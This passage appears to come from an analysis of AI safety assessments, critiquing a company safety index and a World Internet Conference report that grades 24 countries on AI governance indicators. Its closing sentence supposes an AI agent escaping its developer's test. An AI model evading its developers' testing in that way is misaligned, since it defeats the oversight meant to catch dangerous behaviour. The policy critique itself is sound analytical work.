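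Companies also score higher on some indicators for agreeing or cooperating with the institute. Two of the ten information-sharing indicators are whether a company answered the institute's questionnaire and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could reasonably reject such a ban and still test its models well.

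The institute concedes that it has to take companies' official reports as truthful and often cannot distinguish poor safety from poor disclosure. Mistral, for example, came last and has no published framework, although it has signed the EU's Code of Practice, whose safety chapter requires a framework for models with systemic risk. Mistral gets the same grade whether its models are outside that category, it has a framework that only the AI Office has seen, or it is not keeping its promise.

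### The 24-country assessment

The World Internet Conference, whose report on frontier AI appeared in November 2026, assessed countries instead of companies. Its researchers looked at 24 countries, 13 of them high-income, and checked 130 yes-or-no facts about each one, such as whether it has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. They used these facts to place the country in one of five tiers, from S at the top to D, on each of 22 indicators. The indicators belong to six dimensions:

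- institutions and organisation;
- technical safety and evaluation;
- verification and compliance;
- monitoring and emergency response;
- accountability, including for agents and open models;
- international cooperation and capacity building.

A country in tier S or A counts as having "relatively stable arrangements". About two-thirds of the countries reached that level for setting standards, but only about a quarter for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and about a fifth for controls on deployment. The researchers published no overall scores or ranking, which was sensible given how rough the tiers are.

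A country reaches tier A for incident reporting if it has an official channel, a legal duty to report and a public record of handling at least one case since 2024. A country with a new law and no incidents yet would get a B. A "no" means only that the researchers found no evidence in public sources, so governments that publish little get lower ratings. EU law counts separately for France, Germany and Italy. State laws can count for a whole country, so California's reporting duty could earn the United States a "yes" even though Congress has not enacted one.

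The report also sorts risks into five areas and treats crime and other misuse, damage to public information, and failures of critical systems as the most pressing today. Catastrophic risks are in a separate area because their consequences could be severe but nobody knows what would trigger them. The report draws partly on an OECD database of incidents in the news, which grew from about 2,700 records in 2024 to about 4,600 in 2025. The researchers acknowledge that this growth does not measure the increase in actual incidents. Relying on news reports will also give more weight to deepfakes and fraud than to dangers that have not yet materialised.

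However, "most pressing" does not mean "worst". The report recommends tests before deployment, and also advises caution in research that could lead to superintelligence until there is adequate assurance of control. That goes further than TC260's framework.

The authors have close ties to Chinese institutions. Two of the three co-leads, including Zeng Yi, work in Beijing, and the third, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is at Cambridge. The writing group came from the conference's staff and three Beijing institutions. Contributors included Chinese technology companies, CAICT and the state broadcaster's internet company, so companies and official bodies helped with a study of how well governments regulate AI. European experts also contributed, and the report says it represents no institution's position. The ties do not discredit the findings, most of which readers can check against public laws.

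The comparisons are also less independent of each other than they look. Zeng was one of the seven graders for the AI Safety Index, and Ó hÉigeartaigh is a co-author of the study by Saeri and colleagues. If these sources agree, it is partly because the same people worked on them.

The most serious problem is that the indicators can count rules on content and rules on systemic risk as the same thing. One of the 130 facts is whether a country has binding obligations for "general-purpose, generative or frontier AI models". China's rules on what a chatbot may say qualify, and so do the EU's duties to test for cyberattack and loss of control. Another is whether a country requires some form of safety assessment before deployment. A Chinese company's test of 31 content risks would appear to satisfy this. A country could therefore do well on both without any law that covers an agent escaping from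 its developer's test.
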